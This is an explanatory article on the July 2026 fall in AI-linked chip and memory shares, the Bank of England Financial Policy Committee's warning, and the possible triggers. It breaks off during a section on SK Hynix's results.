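# The July 2026 fall in AI shares and the Bank of England's warning of a sharper one

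## What were AI shares, and why does the Bank of England watch them?

AI-linked shares are shares in companies whose expected profits depend on spending on artificial intelligence. These companies include chip designers and chip factories, makers of memory chips, suppliers of network equipment and servers, and the large cloud companies that do most of the spending. As a group, the shares rose very fast in the first half of 2026, but many fell hard in July. The Philadelphia Stock Exchange Semiconductor Index (SOX), which tracks 30 of the world's biggest chipmakers, lost 21% in its worst month since October 2008, according to Fortune's *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (2026). The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, looks for dangers to the country's financial system. In the account of its 25 September meeting, which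 the Bank released on 30 September, the committee looked back on the July fall and warned that a sharper one was possible.

### The supply chain and the money in it

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, divide the AI business into five layers in *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026). The bottom layer is computing power, meaning processors and the memory chips that feed them data. Next come infrastructure (data centres and cloud services), data and the tools for handling it, AI models, and, at the top, the applications people use. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon work in most or all of the layers. Other companies specialise. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures chips that others design, ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon, and SK Hynix of South Korea makes memory chips.

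Most of the money enters at the infrastructure layer and flows to the layers below. The companies that build the largest data centres are called hyperscalers, usually meaning Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which combines reported spending with analysts' forecasts, puts their capital expenditure (spending on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets) at $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026.

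Nvidia's accounts indicate where that money goes next. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the three months to 26 April 2026, including $75.2 billion from data centres. Of the data-centre revenue, $60.4 billion came from processors and related computing hardware, and $14.8 billion from the networking equipment that links them. About half of the data-centre revenue, some $38 billion, came from hyperscale customers, CIO Dive reported. Nvidia was therefore receiving from a handful of buyers each quarter an amount that would have been large for a full year's sales not long before.

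Nvidia in turn pays other companies for parts and manufacturing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, against 13% for the logic, the part that does the calculating. New memory factories are expensive and take years to build, so when demand jumps, supply can't increase quickly and prices jump instead. Micron, a US memory maker, earned $1.91 a share in its fiscal quarter ending in May 2025 and $25.11 a share in the same quarter a year later, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026).

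The profits of some AI companies are costs to others. EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* reports that Amazon raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion and gave rising memory costs as a reason. So some of the extra $20 billion probably buys the same equipment at a higher price.

Further along the chain are Dell, which sells servers, Schneider Electric, which sells electrical equipment, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which make machines for chip factories. Their sales depend on how much a few cloud companies decide to build, since few of these suppliers sell anything to chatbot users. The cloud companies base those decisions on how much they expect customers to pay for AI later. Bad news about the cloud companies' plans can therefore reduce the expected profits of dozens of suppliers on the same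 day.

### The rally of early 2026

A share index tracks the prices of a chosen set of shares, usually giving bigger companies more weight. The S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies, rose 9.5% in the first half of 2026, a good but ordinary result. The SOX rose 87.8% in the second quarter alone. Axios reported that this was the index's biggest quarterly gain in records going back to 1994, a period that includes the dot-com boom.

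Some companies did far better than that. The best performer in the S&P 500 was Sandisk, which makes flash memory for data storage and whose shares rose 858% in six months. Van Doorn and Nguyen (2026) reported in *The 20 best-performing stocks in the S&P 500* that the ten best performers were all technology companies. Most of them sold chips, storage or other hardware. Only 62% of the shares in the index rose.

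A valuation shows how expensive a share is by comparing its price with the profits or cash that the company earns, or that people expect it to earn. A common version is the forward price-to-earnings ratio (forward P/E), the price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. At a ratio of 20, a buyer pays $20 for each dollar of expected annual profit. The figures below come from van Doorn and Nguyen.

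| | Main product | Price change, first half of 2026 | Change in expected profit per share | Forward P/E, end of 2025 | Forward P/E, end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | Flash memory | 858% | 987% | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Micron | Memory | 304% | 294% | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Intel | Processors | 278% | 123% | 61.2 | 103.8 |
| Dell | Servers | 243% | 79% | 11.1 | 21.2 |
| Applied Materials | Chip-making machines | 181% | 55% | 26.0 | 47.3 |
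| S&P 500 | | 9.5% | | 22.5 | 20.3 |

Sandisk's share price rose almost tenfold, but its ratio of price to expected profit fell slightly because analysts raised their profit forecasts even faster. Buyers of Intel, Dell and Applied Materials shares, however, were paying much more than before for each dollar of expected profit. A low ratio doesn't prove that a share is a bargain. Van Doorn and Nguyen attribute Micron's low ratio to investors' worry that the memory business goes through booms and busts. The company lost $5.83 billion in its 2023 fiscal year.

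The gains were also narrow. The Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) fell 1% as a group in the first half, while roughly 45 companies around the world that supply the AI build-out returned 100%. Shaan Raithatha, an economist at the fund manager Vanguard, gave both figures in the market pages of Schickling's *Economics and markets* (2026). Raithatha said investors had begun to doubt whether the hyperscalers would earn enough on their spending, and had moved into the companies that receive it. That bet is slightly odd, because the suppliers' sales depend on the hyperscalers continuing to spend.

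South Korea had the most lopsided market. Samsung Electronics, the world's largest memory maker, passed $1 trillion in market value by early May (Axios, 2026). The KOSPI, the country's main share index, rose 101.1% in the first half of the year, while the KOSDAQ, the index of its second market, fell 1.0%. Samsung and SK Hynix together grew from about 35% of the KOSPI's value to 55%, according to Korea Exchange figures in Financial News' *KOSPI Soars 101% While KOSDAQ Falls 1% as Market Polarization Deepens* (2026). Individual investors bought a net 86 trillion won of the two shares. By June, more than half of the money in any fund that tracked the KOSPI was in these two chipmakers.

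The same had happened to world markets, to a lesser degree. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), AI companies made up about half of the value of the S&P 500 in June 2026, up from about a quarter in 2022, and the S&P 500 made up around half of the value of the world's listed shares. AI companies in that index therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the value of the world's listed shares. Such estimates depend on which companies are counted as AI companies. Frost and colleagues counted only the 20 largest listed AI firms and found that they made up 30–40% of the market in the US, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands at the end of 2025.

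### Words for falls, funds and borrowing

By market convention, a correction is a fall in prices of 10% or more from a recent high. Central banks use the word more loosely. In its July 2026 report, the Bank of England used it for a hypothetical 45% fall in US shares over six quarters, which most traders would call a crash. A drawdown is the percentage fall from a peak to a later low. If an index climbs from 100 to 200 and then drops to 150, the drawdown is 25%, even though someone who bought at the start is still 50% ahead. The July 2026 fall therefore affected people who had bought in January quite differently from those who had bought in June.

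Leverage means using borrowed money or derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else) to hold more assets than one's own money would buy. Suppose an investor puts $100 of savings and $100 of borrowed money into a share. If the share falls 20%, the investor loses $40, or 40% of the savings, and still owes the full loan.

Hedge funds are private investment funds, mostly for institutions and wealthy people, that often borrow and can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of assets, often copying an index, and its own shares trade on a stock exchange, so anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. Both contributed to the rally. Hedge funds had crowded into chipmakers in the months before June, and ordinary investors had bought the same shares through ETFs.

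### The Financial Policy Committee

The committee was created in response to the 2008 financial crisis, when the British government had to rescue several banks. Policymakers concluded that supervising banks one by one was not enough and that someone had to watch the system as a whole. The FPC dates from 2011, and the legislation behind it took effect on 1 April 2013. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page, it normally has thirteen members: six from the Bank, including the Governor; five from outside; the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct; and a Treasury official without a vote.

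*Financial Policy Committee of the Bank* (1998), a part of the Bank of England Act 1998 that Parliament added in 2012, sets out the committee's legal purpose. The committee's main task is to identify, monitor and act against systemic risks, which the Act defines as threats to the stability of the whole UK financial system or a large part of it. The Act's examples include unsustainable levels of leverage, debt or credit growth. Subject to that task, the committee must also support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment. Even to protect stability, it may not take measures that it believes would seriously weaken the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth over the medium or long term.

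The committee can give binding directions to the FCA and to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. Through them it can, for example, make banks hold more capital against losses. It can also make recommendations, and the two regulators must either follow these or explain publicly why they haven't. The committee can't control the share price of a chipmaker in New York or Seoul, but it can make sure that British banks could survive a fall, and say publicly that it sees a danger. Such warnings are part of its job, because section 9F of the Act requires members to take into account what they can contribute by disclosing their views on possible systemic risks.

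The FPC usually meets four times a year. In each round, staff first brief members on markets, global weak points, household and company debt, and the strength of banks and other lenders. Members then discuss particular risks and make their decisions at a formal meeting. The Bank of England's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* describes this sequence.

Section 9U of the Act, *Publication of record of meetings* (1998), gives the Bank six weeks after each meeting to publish a Record, which must set out every decision, including any decision to do nothing, and summarise the discussion behind it. The Record is fairly short and consists of judgements. The Bank lays out its evidence at length, with charts and worked scenarios, in the Financial Stability Report, which appears only twice a year and goes to Parliament. The July 2026 edition ran to more than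 120 pages. Most of its data stop at 25 June, three days after the SOX reached its record high, so it describes the market almost exactly at the top. The next Report was not due until November, so the warning from the committee's September meeting came out in a Record alone, on the date the Bank had already announced in its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026).

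### Why a British committee watches foreign shares

Very few of the companies in this story have their main listing in London, and British share indices hold far less AI than American or Korean ones. But under section 9C of the Act, it is "immaterial whether the risk arises in the United Kingdom or elsewhere". The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) explains that because the UK is an open economy and a global financial centre, trouble in foreign markets can reach it, above all by making borrowing more expensive or harder. In its July 2026 report, the Bank judged that a fall in share prices on its own would be unlikely to endanger the UK financial system directly. It was more worried about a fall that leverage and crowded positions made deeper, or one that spread into the market for government debt.

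## How far did AI shares fall in July 2026, and where?

The fall was steepest among companies that sell chips and memory, and in the stock markets those companies dominate. It was hard to see elsewhere, as the S&P 500 ended July almost exactly where it had started and the London and Hong Kong markets rose.

| | What it is | Change over July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | US maker of flash memory | almost −50% |
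| STAR 50 | Technology companies listed in Shanghai | −25.9% |
| ChiNext | Growth companies listed in Shenzhen | −23.0% |
| KOSPI | South Korea's main index | −22.2% |
| KOSDAQ | South Korea's second market | −21.4% |
| SOX | 30 large chipmakers | −21% |
| TSMC | Taiwanese chip manufacturer (its US-traded shares) | −15% |
| Taiex | Taiwan's main index | −6.5% |
| Shanghai Composite | Shares listed in Shanghai | −6.4% |
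| Nasdaq Composite | US index with many technology companies | −3.2% |
| S&P 500 | About 500 large US companies | −0.1% |
| Equal-weighted S&P 500 | The same companies, all counted equally | +1.3% |
| FTSE 100 | Large companies listed in London | about +4% |
| Hang Seng | Hong Kong's main index | +13.1% |

Chip shares had peaked before July began and jumped in the last days of the month, so an investor who checked an account on 29 or 30 July saw much bigger losses than the monthly figures show.

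### The chip index

The SOX set its record high on 22 June. Fortune reported that the July fall erased $2.2 trillion of its market value and left the index 23% below that record at the end of the month. All 30 of its shares had fallen since 22 June, more than half of them by at least 25%.

The SOX ended July 23% below its record high, even after rising 8.3% in the final two sessions. If the record high is set at 100, the index finished the month at 77. The 8.3% rise is measured from the low, so the low, at the close on 29 July, was 77 divided by 1.083, or about 71. That is about 29% below the record high, and the index would have to rise 41% from there to get back to 100.

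The SOX lost 21% in July and ended the month at 77, so it must have started at about 97. It had therefore already slipped 2% or 3% in the last days of June.

The index rose 87.8% in the second quarter, then fell 21% in July. The fall erased a little less than half of the second quarter's gain and left the index nearly 50% above its level at the end of March.

The SOX also swung sharply as it fell. It closed at least 4% higher or lower than the day before on nearly half of July's 22 trading days. It moved by at least 2% within the day on all 22, which Fortune noted had not happened since 2020. Realised volatility measures how much daily changes have varied over a past period, scaled up to a yearly rate. For the SOX over 60 days it reached about 66%, according to 金融界's *AI没有退潮，反而加速逻辑闭环了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. Fortune gave no number but described the reading as the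 highest since the start of the Covid pandemic, and said only the 2008 financial crisis had produced a similar level in the past two decades.

Daily volatility is yearly volatility divided by about 16, the square root of the number of trading days in a year. A yearly volatility of 66% therefore corresponds to a typical daily move of about 4%, and 16% to about 1%. Some of that 66% comes from the rally, because realised volatility counts rises as well as falls, and the 60 trading days to the end of July began in early May.

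### South Korea and Taiwan

The KOSPI fell by about as much as the SOX over the month, but it had been much further down. It first closed above 9,000 on 18 June, at 9,063.84, as Lee (2026), in *Chip giants push KOSPI past 9,000, masking broader market weakness*, reported. By 27 July it had lost a quarter of that. Then came four extraordinary days:

- On Tuesday 28 July the index fell 10.8%, to 6,023.63, according to Lee (2026), in *'Black Tuesday'*.
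- On Wednesday it fell more than 8% within the day, which triggered a trading halt, as The Straits Times' *South Korean stocks tumble a second day, sparking trading suspension* (2026) recounts. At one point it was more than 12% down, below 5,300, according to 每日经济新闻's *韩国KOSPI指数跌超12%失守5300点 SK海力士跌超18%* (2026), a Chinese news flash. It recovered about half of that loss and closed 6% down, at 5,663.24, as Lee (2026), in *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off*, reported.
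- On Thursday it rose more than 5%, lost the whole gain and closed lower again, at about 5,594.
- On Friday it rose 17.9%, to 6,595.45, the largest one-day gain in its history. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI rockets 18% in record-breaking rally*, found only one other day on which it had gained more than 10%: 30 October 2008.

The index ended the week's trading 2.4% below its level of 27 July, even though it rose 17.9% after three falls that came to just over 17%. The rise started from a lower base, so undoing the falls would have taken a rise of almost 21%.

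Taiwan followed a similar but milder course. The Taiex closed June at 46,125.91 (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan shares close up 2.5%*, 2026) and July at 43,119.75, after gaining 3,186 points on the final day (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan shares close up 7.98%*, 2026). That was the index's largest one-day points gain on record, and TSMC's Taiwanese shares rose 10%, the exchange's daily limit (Focus Taiwan, *Taiex posts record one-day point gain as TSMC hits 10% limit*, 2026).

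A side-by-side comparison best shows how much the choice of dates matters. The low here is the close on 29 July in New York and on 30 July in Seoul and Taipei, the last before each market rebounded.

| | Date in June | From that date to the low | From 30 June to the low | Over the whole of July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOX | 22 June | −29% | −27% | −21% |
| KOSPI | 18 June | −38% | −34% | −22% |
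| Taiex | 22 June | −16% | −13% | −6.5% |

The Taiwanese starting point is the 22 June close of 47,741.51 implied by Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close down 1.34%* (2026). If either Asian index closed higher on another day in June, its full drawdown was a little larger than the table shows. FE fundinfo's *Weekly market update* also put the KOSPI more than 37% below its peak during the last week of July.

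If July had ended one trading day earlier, the KOSPI's loss for the month would have been 34% instead of 22%, and the Taiex's would have doubled. Calendar-month figures suit comparisons such as "the worst month since October 2008" because nobody chose the dates to make a point. But a month can miss part of the drop if it begins after the peak and ends after the low, as July did. A peak-to-low figure captures the whole drop, but it relies on picking the two most extreme days in hindsight, and very few people buy at the exact top and sell at the exact bottom. The low matters most to investors who have borrowed, because a lender may make them sell before any rebound.

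In South Korea, the losses went well beyond the chipmakers. Exchange data in Prokerala's *7 in 10 S. Korean stocks fall in July* (2026) show that 62% of KOSPI companies and 75% of KOSDAQ companies lost value over the month. Some of the largest falls had little to do with AI. Kolon TissueGene, a biotechnology company, fell 86%, the most of any KOSDAQ company, and the media company Contentree JoongAng fell 67% after its parent group ran short of cash.

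The KOSDAQ fell by almost the same percentage as the KOSPI in July, but it had entirely missed the rally in the first half of the year and ended the month about 22% down on the year. The KOSPI had doubled in the first half, so even after July it was about 56% higher than at the start of January.

### Japan and mainland China

Japanese shares also fell, but less sharply than South Korean ones. AsiaOne's *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026) reported a drop of 2.8% in Tokyo on 16 July, when South Korea's KOSPI lost 6.4%. On 31 July the Nikkei 225, Japan's best-known index, rose 4% to 64,362, according to BNN Bloomberg's *South Korea’s Kospi index jumps nearly 18%* (2026). SoftBank, an investment group that owns part of OpenAI, gained 13.8% that day, and Tokyo Electron, which makes chip-making machines, gained 6.2%. The index rose less than these two shares because it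 also includes many other kinds of company.

In mainland China, the Shanghai Composite lost 6.4% and the CSI 300, which covers large companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 7.9%, while the STAR 50 and ChiNext lost about a quarter of their value, according to 金融界's *全球洞察｜AI 行情剧烈回调* (2026). The other 金融界 article gives the same losses for the STAR 50 and ChiNext. Its figures for the July falls of the SOX and KOSPI, 20.66% and 22.19%, match those from Fortune and the Korea Exchange, so its Chinese figures are probably sound too. July was the STAR 50's worst month since its launch.

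The split within China follows the AI supply chain. ChiNext includes makers of optical parts and circuit boards for data centres, and the STAR 50 includes chip manufacturers and their equipment suppliers. According to 金融界, the AI companies listed in Hong Kong are mostly cloud providers and application sellers. The Hang Seng rose 13.1% in July, and an index of Hong Kong's technology companies rose 8%. On 16 July, for example, when Shanghai fell 1.8%, AsiaOne described the Hang Seng as an outlier, up 1.3% with help from Alibaba, which develops AI models and runs a large cloud business.

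### Single companies

Memory makers, which had risen the most, also fell the most. A $100 investment in Sandisk at the start of the year would have been worth $958 by the end of June, $594 by 16 July, based on the year-to-date gain that AsiaOne reported, and roughly $500 by the end of July. The shares lost nearly half their value in July but were still worth about five times their price at the start of the year.

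Micron's shares followed a similar but less extreme path. Their gain for the year shrank from 304% at the end of June to just under 199% on 16 July, a fall in price of about 26% in little more than two weeks.

Shares in the two Korean memory makers fell and then rebounded sharply in the last four trading days of July. SK Hynix fell 29.9% from Tuesday to Thursday and rose 29.95% on Friday, after touching the 30% daily limit. Samsung fell 19.3% and then rose 26.8%, its largest daily gain on record. Samsung finished about 2% higher than it had been on Monday, but SK Hynix finished about 9% lower because its Friday rise started from a much lower price. Lee's statement that the Friday rally erased the losses of the previous three sessions is therefore true of Samsung but not of SK Hynix.

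TSMC's shares fell by a smaller percentage than the memory makers' did, but the company is so large that it lost more market value than most of them could have. Its American depositary receipts, which let investors trade a foreign company's shares in the US, fell 15% in July. That was a loss of more than $380 billion, roughly a sixth of the SOX's total. The US-traded shares fell 2.3% on 16 July, even though the company reported a higher profit that day than analysts had expected.

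### The shares that rose

In July the S&P 500 lost 0.1%, while an equal-weighted version of the index gained 1.3%, according to data from the financial information company FactSet in 凤凰网's *AI牛市最糟糕的时候过去了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. The ordinary index gives bigger companies more weight, so a 1% move in Nvidia affects it far more than a 1% move in a freight company. The equal-weighted version counts every company alike and therefore comes closer to describing the typical share. Seven of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose in July, while information technology, industrials, materials and utilities fell.

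FE fundinfo put the S&P 500's loss somewhat higher, at 2%, perhaps because it took its measurement before the final rally ended. Both figures are much smaller than the 21% fall in chipmakers' shares.

On 16 July, for example, the S&P 500 fell 0.5% although nearly three in four of its shares rose. The healthcare company Abbott gained 10.7% and the freight company JB Hunt gained 8%, both after good results. But Nvidia fell 2.4% and pulled the index down more than any other company did.

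Several of the biggest spenders on AI also gained. Microsoft rose 15.5% on 30 July, its best day in nearly 18 years, after reporting better profits than expected. 凤凰网 put the increase in its market value at about $550 billion, a one-day record and equal to a quarter of what the whole SOX lost in the month. Amazon rose more than 15% in the same week. Meta fell nearly 8% after reporting its results, and Apple also fell.

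In London the FTSE 100 reached a record high of 10,951 on 29 July, the same day the SOX closed about 29% below its peak. The British index has few technology companies, and FE fundinfo thought that its banks and energy companies attracted some of the money leaving chip shares. Energy shares rose 14% over the month, and technology shares rose 21%, the most of any sector. London's technology companies mostly sell software, and their shares had fallen in February because investors feared that AI would replace their products.

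### Was it an AI correction?

The SOX, the KOSPI, the Taiex and the two Chinese technology indices all fell by at least 10%, the conventional threshold for a correction. Most of them fell by 20% or more, which traders often call a bear market. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq lost far less than 10% over the month.

The fall was concentrated in companies that sell equipment, especially memory, to the large cloud companies. The cloud companies' shares are AI-linked too, but two of the most important ended the month with some of their best days in years, so "AI correction" is a loose name for what happened. In South Korea the name is too narrow, because most listed companies fell, including many that have no part in the AI business.

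The name is still defensible. Much of the selling came from worry that spending on AI would slow, and shares in the companies most exposed to that spending fell the most. The S&P 500 also steadied only late in the month. Before the rebound, it had closed below its average of the previous 50 trading days for six sessions in a row, so a month that ended on 29 July would have looked worse for the wider market as well.

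But AI companies in the S&P 500 can have fallen by only a few percent as a group, with gains at companies like Microsoft making up for most of the chipmakers' losses. The index lost just 0.1%, and the equal-weighted figure suggests that the typical share rose only a little. AI companies make up about half of the index by the Bank of England's count, so if they had all fallen 21%, as the SOX did, and the other half had stayed flat, the index would have lost about 10%.

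## What set off the fall?

The explanation that best fits the dates of the July fall is that, after a huge rise, many investors held the same shares and became less sure that the cloud companies' spending would keep growing fast enough to support the prices. No single announcement started the fall. Investors were already pulling money out of chip funds by 24 June, a week before the first big drop, and much of the news that people later blamed came too late or was followed by rising prices.

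News has to come before the fall to count as a trigger, and the shares it affects most should move in the expected direction when it arrives. It must also give investors a reason to value the shares less, such as lower expected profits or a higher return demanded for waiting for those profits. Prices can also fall with little news, when enough holders sell to take their gains.

| Date | News | Prices |
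|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Broadcom repeats its target for AI chip sales without raising it | Broadcom −12% the next day |
| 22 June | | SOX closes at a record high |
| Week to 24 June | Investors withdraw about $11 billion from US chip funds | |
| 24 June | Micron reports record results | Technology shares recover on 25 June |
| 1 July | Bloomberg News reports that Meta will sell spare computing capacity | SOX −6.3%, Meta +8.8% |
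| 2 July | US jobs figures are weak | SOX −5.4%, Dow Jones index at a record |
| 16 July | TSMC beats profit forecasts and plans to spend more; the Bank of Korea raises interest rates | TSMC's US-traded shares −2.3%, KOSPI −6.4% |
| 28–29 July | SK Hynix narrowly misses sales forecasts (results that week) | KOSPI −16% over two days |
| 29 July | The Federal Reserve holds rates, with three votes for a rise | SOX closes at its low |
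| 30–31 July | Microsoft and Amazon have reaffirmed their AI spending | SOX +8.3% over two days |

The SOX fell in two stages, so a cause that fits only one of them can't explain the whole month. On a scale where its record high is 100, the SOX went from about 97 at the end of June to 86 on 2 July. More than half of the month's net loss came in those first two sessions. The index then recovered slightly, and on 13 July it was a little over 11% below its record, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch* (2026). It fell by about a fifth from that level to its low on 29 July.

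### Broadcom and Micron in June

Broadcom helps Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic design their own AI processors, so its forecasts are an early sign of what large buyers are planning. On 3 June Broadcom (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $22.2 billion, 48% more than a year earlier. AI chips brought in $10.8 billion, and the company expected that to rise to $16.0 billion the next quarter.

Broadcom's shares nevertheless fell more than 12% the next day. Revenue was 0.4% below the average analyst forecast, the first miss since December 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom revenue miss stuns Wall Street, and its stock sinks after-hours* (2026). Investors had also hoped that the chief executive, Hock Tan, would raise the target of more than $100 billion in AI chip revenue for the 2027 fiscal year, but he only repeated it.

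That target works out at over $25 billion a quarter, well above the $16 billion that Broadcom expected for the summer. But Tan also said that new orders were not for immediate delivery, because customers had to get other things in place first. That was a reason for caution, since orders delivered later are worth somewhat less today and give customers more time to change their minds.

Broadcom's news came too early to have triggered July's fall. The SOX reached its record high 19 days later, so investors in other chipmakers had evidently stopped worrying about it. The episode is better evidence of how high expectations had become, since a company could report growth of almost half and lose an eighth of its market value the next day.

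Micron's results of 24 June contained a reason to worry about memory prices, though it was not obvious from the headline figures. Micron (2026) reported revenue of $41.5 billion, up 74% in a single quarter, and forecast about $50 billion for the next one, a rise of 21%. Its production costs had risen only 5%, so most of the extra revenue probably came from higher prices. Revenue per dollar of production cost is therefore a rough gauge of prices, although it also changes with the mix of products sold. It rose by about 66% that quarter, and the forecast implied a further rise of about 10%, so memory prices were apparently still rising, but much more slowly.

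On its call with analysts, Micron described 16 new long-term supply agreements, which commit customers to buy set volumes, typically until the end of 2030. The largest generally have a price floor and, for existing products, a ceiling at the market price of the second quarter of 2026. Micron expects about 40% of its revenue to come from contracts with fixed prices or with ceilings near that level once it has signed all the agreements it plans. It was giving up further price rises on that part of its business in exchange for protection against a slump. Micron said even the floor prices would give it better margins than the best quarter of any earlier boom.

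Slower price rises matter because Micron's profits depend heavily on price. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, had risen from 38% to 85% in a year. If memory prices had been half as high, with the same volumes and costs, the quarter's operating profit would have been 62% lower.

But investors' first reaction was to buy. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) credited Micron's results with ending a slide in technology shares. BNN Bloomberg, using LSEG Lipper data, reported that funds lost $11 billion in the week to 24 June, the biggest weekly outflow this century. Those withdrawals can't have been a response to Micron either, because its call on 24 June began at 4.30pm in New York, after the stock market had closed. The same funds had taken in about $12 billion over the previous two weeks, so some of the sellers may have bought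 only recently.

There is only a weak case that investors studied the contracts over the following days and changed their minds. Micron fell more than 10% on 1 July, but that was a week later, with a rally in between.

### Meta's spare capacity

The first sharp drop came on Wednesday 1 July, when Bloomberg News reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess AI computing capacity. Meta gained 8.8% while chipmakers fell 6.3%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends choppy session lower as tech shares drop* (2026).

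Meta is one of the biggest buyers of AI chips. If it has more computing power than it can use, it may order fewer. The capacity it rents out could also replace chips that other companies would have bought. Both would hurt suppliers, while Meta would earn money from equipment that would otherwise stand idle. This would explain why the shares moved in opposite directions.

No other news in the timeline matches a large fall in the SOX so closely, but the link is circumstantial. The Straits Times mentioned existing concerns about high valuations and heavy AI spending, along with caution about US-Iran talks before a long holiday weekend. The selling continued on Thursday. In *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*, Constantin (2026) described the two sessions as a move from companies that build AI infrastructure to companies that sell software. Apple rose 5% on Thursday after Bloomberg reported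 a large order for folding iPhones, and helped lift the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies to a record.

Meta's later behaviour doesn't fit very well with the gloomy reading that it had bought too many computers. When it reported results at the end of July, it stuck to its vast spending plans, according to FE fundinfo. Renting out spare capacity may even make it easier for Meta to keep buying, because it makes ordering too much less risky.

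The date may have mattered too. 1 July was the first trading day after the SOX's best quarter ever, and some fund managers may have waited for the quarter to end before selling their winners. That is a guess, but it would help explain why the selling was so broad. Sandisk, Applied Materials and Lam Research all fell roughly 10% that day, and Intel and Marvell fell about 9%.

### Doubts about the cloud companies' spending

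Most people who explained the fall at the time blamed a broader worry than any of these, that the hyperscalers could not keep raising capital expenditure. Fortune attributed much of July's volatility to closer scrutiny of their spending plans, and AsiaOne reported on 16 July that the worry had weighed on chip shares for weeks.

A supplier's share price can fall even if none of its customers cuts its budget. Suppose the cloud companies spend $100 billion one year and $150 billion the next, and a chipmaker receives the same fraction of that spending each year. Its sales grow by 50%. If the cloud companies then spend $150 billion again, its sales stop growing, even though their spending is still at a record. Investors who had bought the shares expecting several more years of rapid growth would now pay much less for them.

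In early July analysts still forecast rapid growth. Those at BofA Securities expected worldwide spending on cloud and AI infrastructure to approach $1.5 trillion by 2027, a rise of 40–50% in a year. Brokers were raising their price targets for chipmakers, and the average target for Micron was more than 60% above its share price. BNN Bloomberg described much of the anxiety as concern about what-if scenarios in which falling shares and spending cuts followed one another. The fear was not a response to any announced spending cut.

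TSMC's results on 16 July don't fit easily with a simple explanation of the fall. The company makes processors for nearly everyone in the business, and it beat forecasts for both profit and revenue. It also said it would spend more on equipment and factories than planned, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026). A manufacturer does that when it expects more orders. Yet its US-traded shares fell that day and were down more than 3% on Friday afternoon. Sandisk shares fell 12.6% that Thursday, and Micron shares fell 5.6%.

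The news is less encouraging for anyone worried about oversupply, because prices collapse if many new factories open just as demand slows. According to Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 Post Call earnings summary*, Micron planned to invest about $27 billion in its 2026 fiscal year and more in 2027, mostly to expand capacity. Micron expected shortages to last beyond 2027 and supply to improve only gradually in 2028, but strong results for the spring of 2026 couldn't show whether that forecast was right. Charles Lemonides, chief investment officer at Valueworks, told Fortune that profit margins were so far from historical norms that they would probably come down, and that the question was when.

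At the end of the month, Amazon and Microsoft reaffirmed plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI over the next year, and the SOX rose 8.3% on 30 and 31 July. This is some of the better evidence that worry about spending had driven prices down, since reassurance about spending apparently pushed them up. However, bargain hunters and a pause in forced selling could also have produced a rebound.

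Investors reacted differently to different companies' spending. Microsoft's shares jumped after its cloud revenue beat expectations, while Meta's fell after it narrowed its profit forecast slightly and kept its spending plans. The four largest hyperscalers still gained about 10% as a group in July, and their cloud revenue was growing by around 45% a year, according to Vontobel's *Investors' Outlook* (2026). Investors seem to have doubted how long the suppliers could go on earning such extraordinary profits from their customers. If they had concluded that AI as a whole was a bad business, they would have sold the hyperscalers' shares too.

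### Cheaper open models

An open model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Fortune listed the spread of such models among the reasons for the fall, because they can be cheaper to run and need less infrastructure. Vontobel wrote in September that AI breakthroughs in China had revived the debate about returns on AI investment.

A cheap model could hurt a chipmaker in two ways. If it can produce an equally good answer with half the computing, the same number of answers needs half as many chips. Free or cheap competitors also limit what other AI developers can charge, which leaves them less money to spend on computing. But lower prices could also increase demand for chips. If each answer needs half the computing and people ask for three times as many, demand for chips rises by half. Vontobel found that demand for computing was still exceptionally strong when the cloud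 companies reported, and that supply could not keep up.

This explanation is hard to test against dates because models spread over months. Neither of the two big falls in early July followed a release that Fortune or Vontobel named. The explanation does fit the fact that cloud and software companies, which would benefit from cheaper computing, did better than chipmakers. But the same pattern would appear if investors were simply selling the shares that had risen most. Open models probably added to the doubts about spending, but there is little reason to think they set off the fall on their own.

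### SK Hynix and the last week of July

The heaviest selling in Seoul came in the last week of July. FE fundinfo reported that the KOSPI fell 15% after SK Hynix narrowly missed ambitious forecasts for sales growth. The index lost about 16% over Tuesday 28 and Wednesday 29 July but did not fall 15% in any single session, so the reported figure probably refers to most of that two-day drop.

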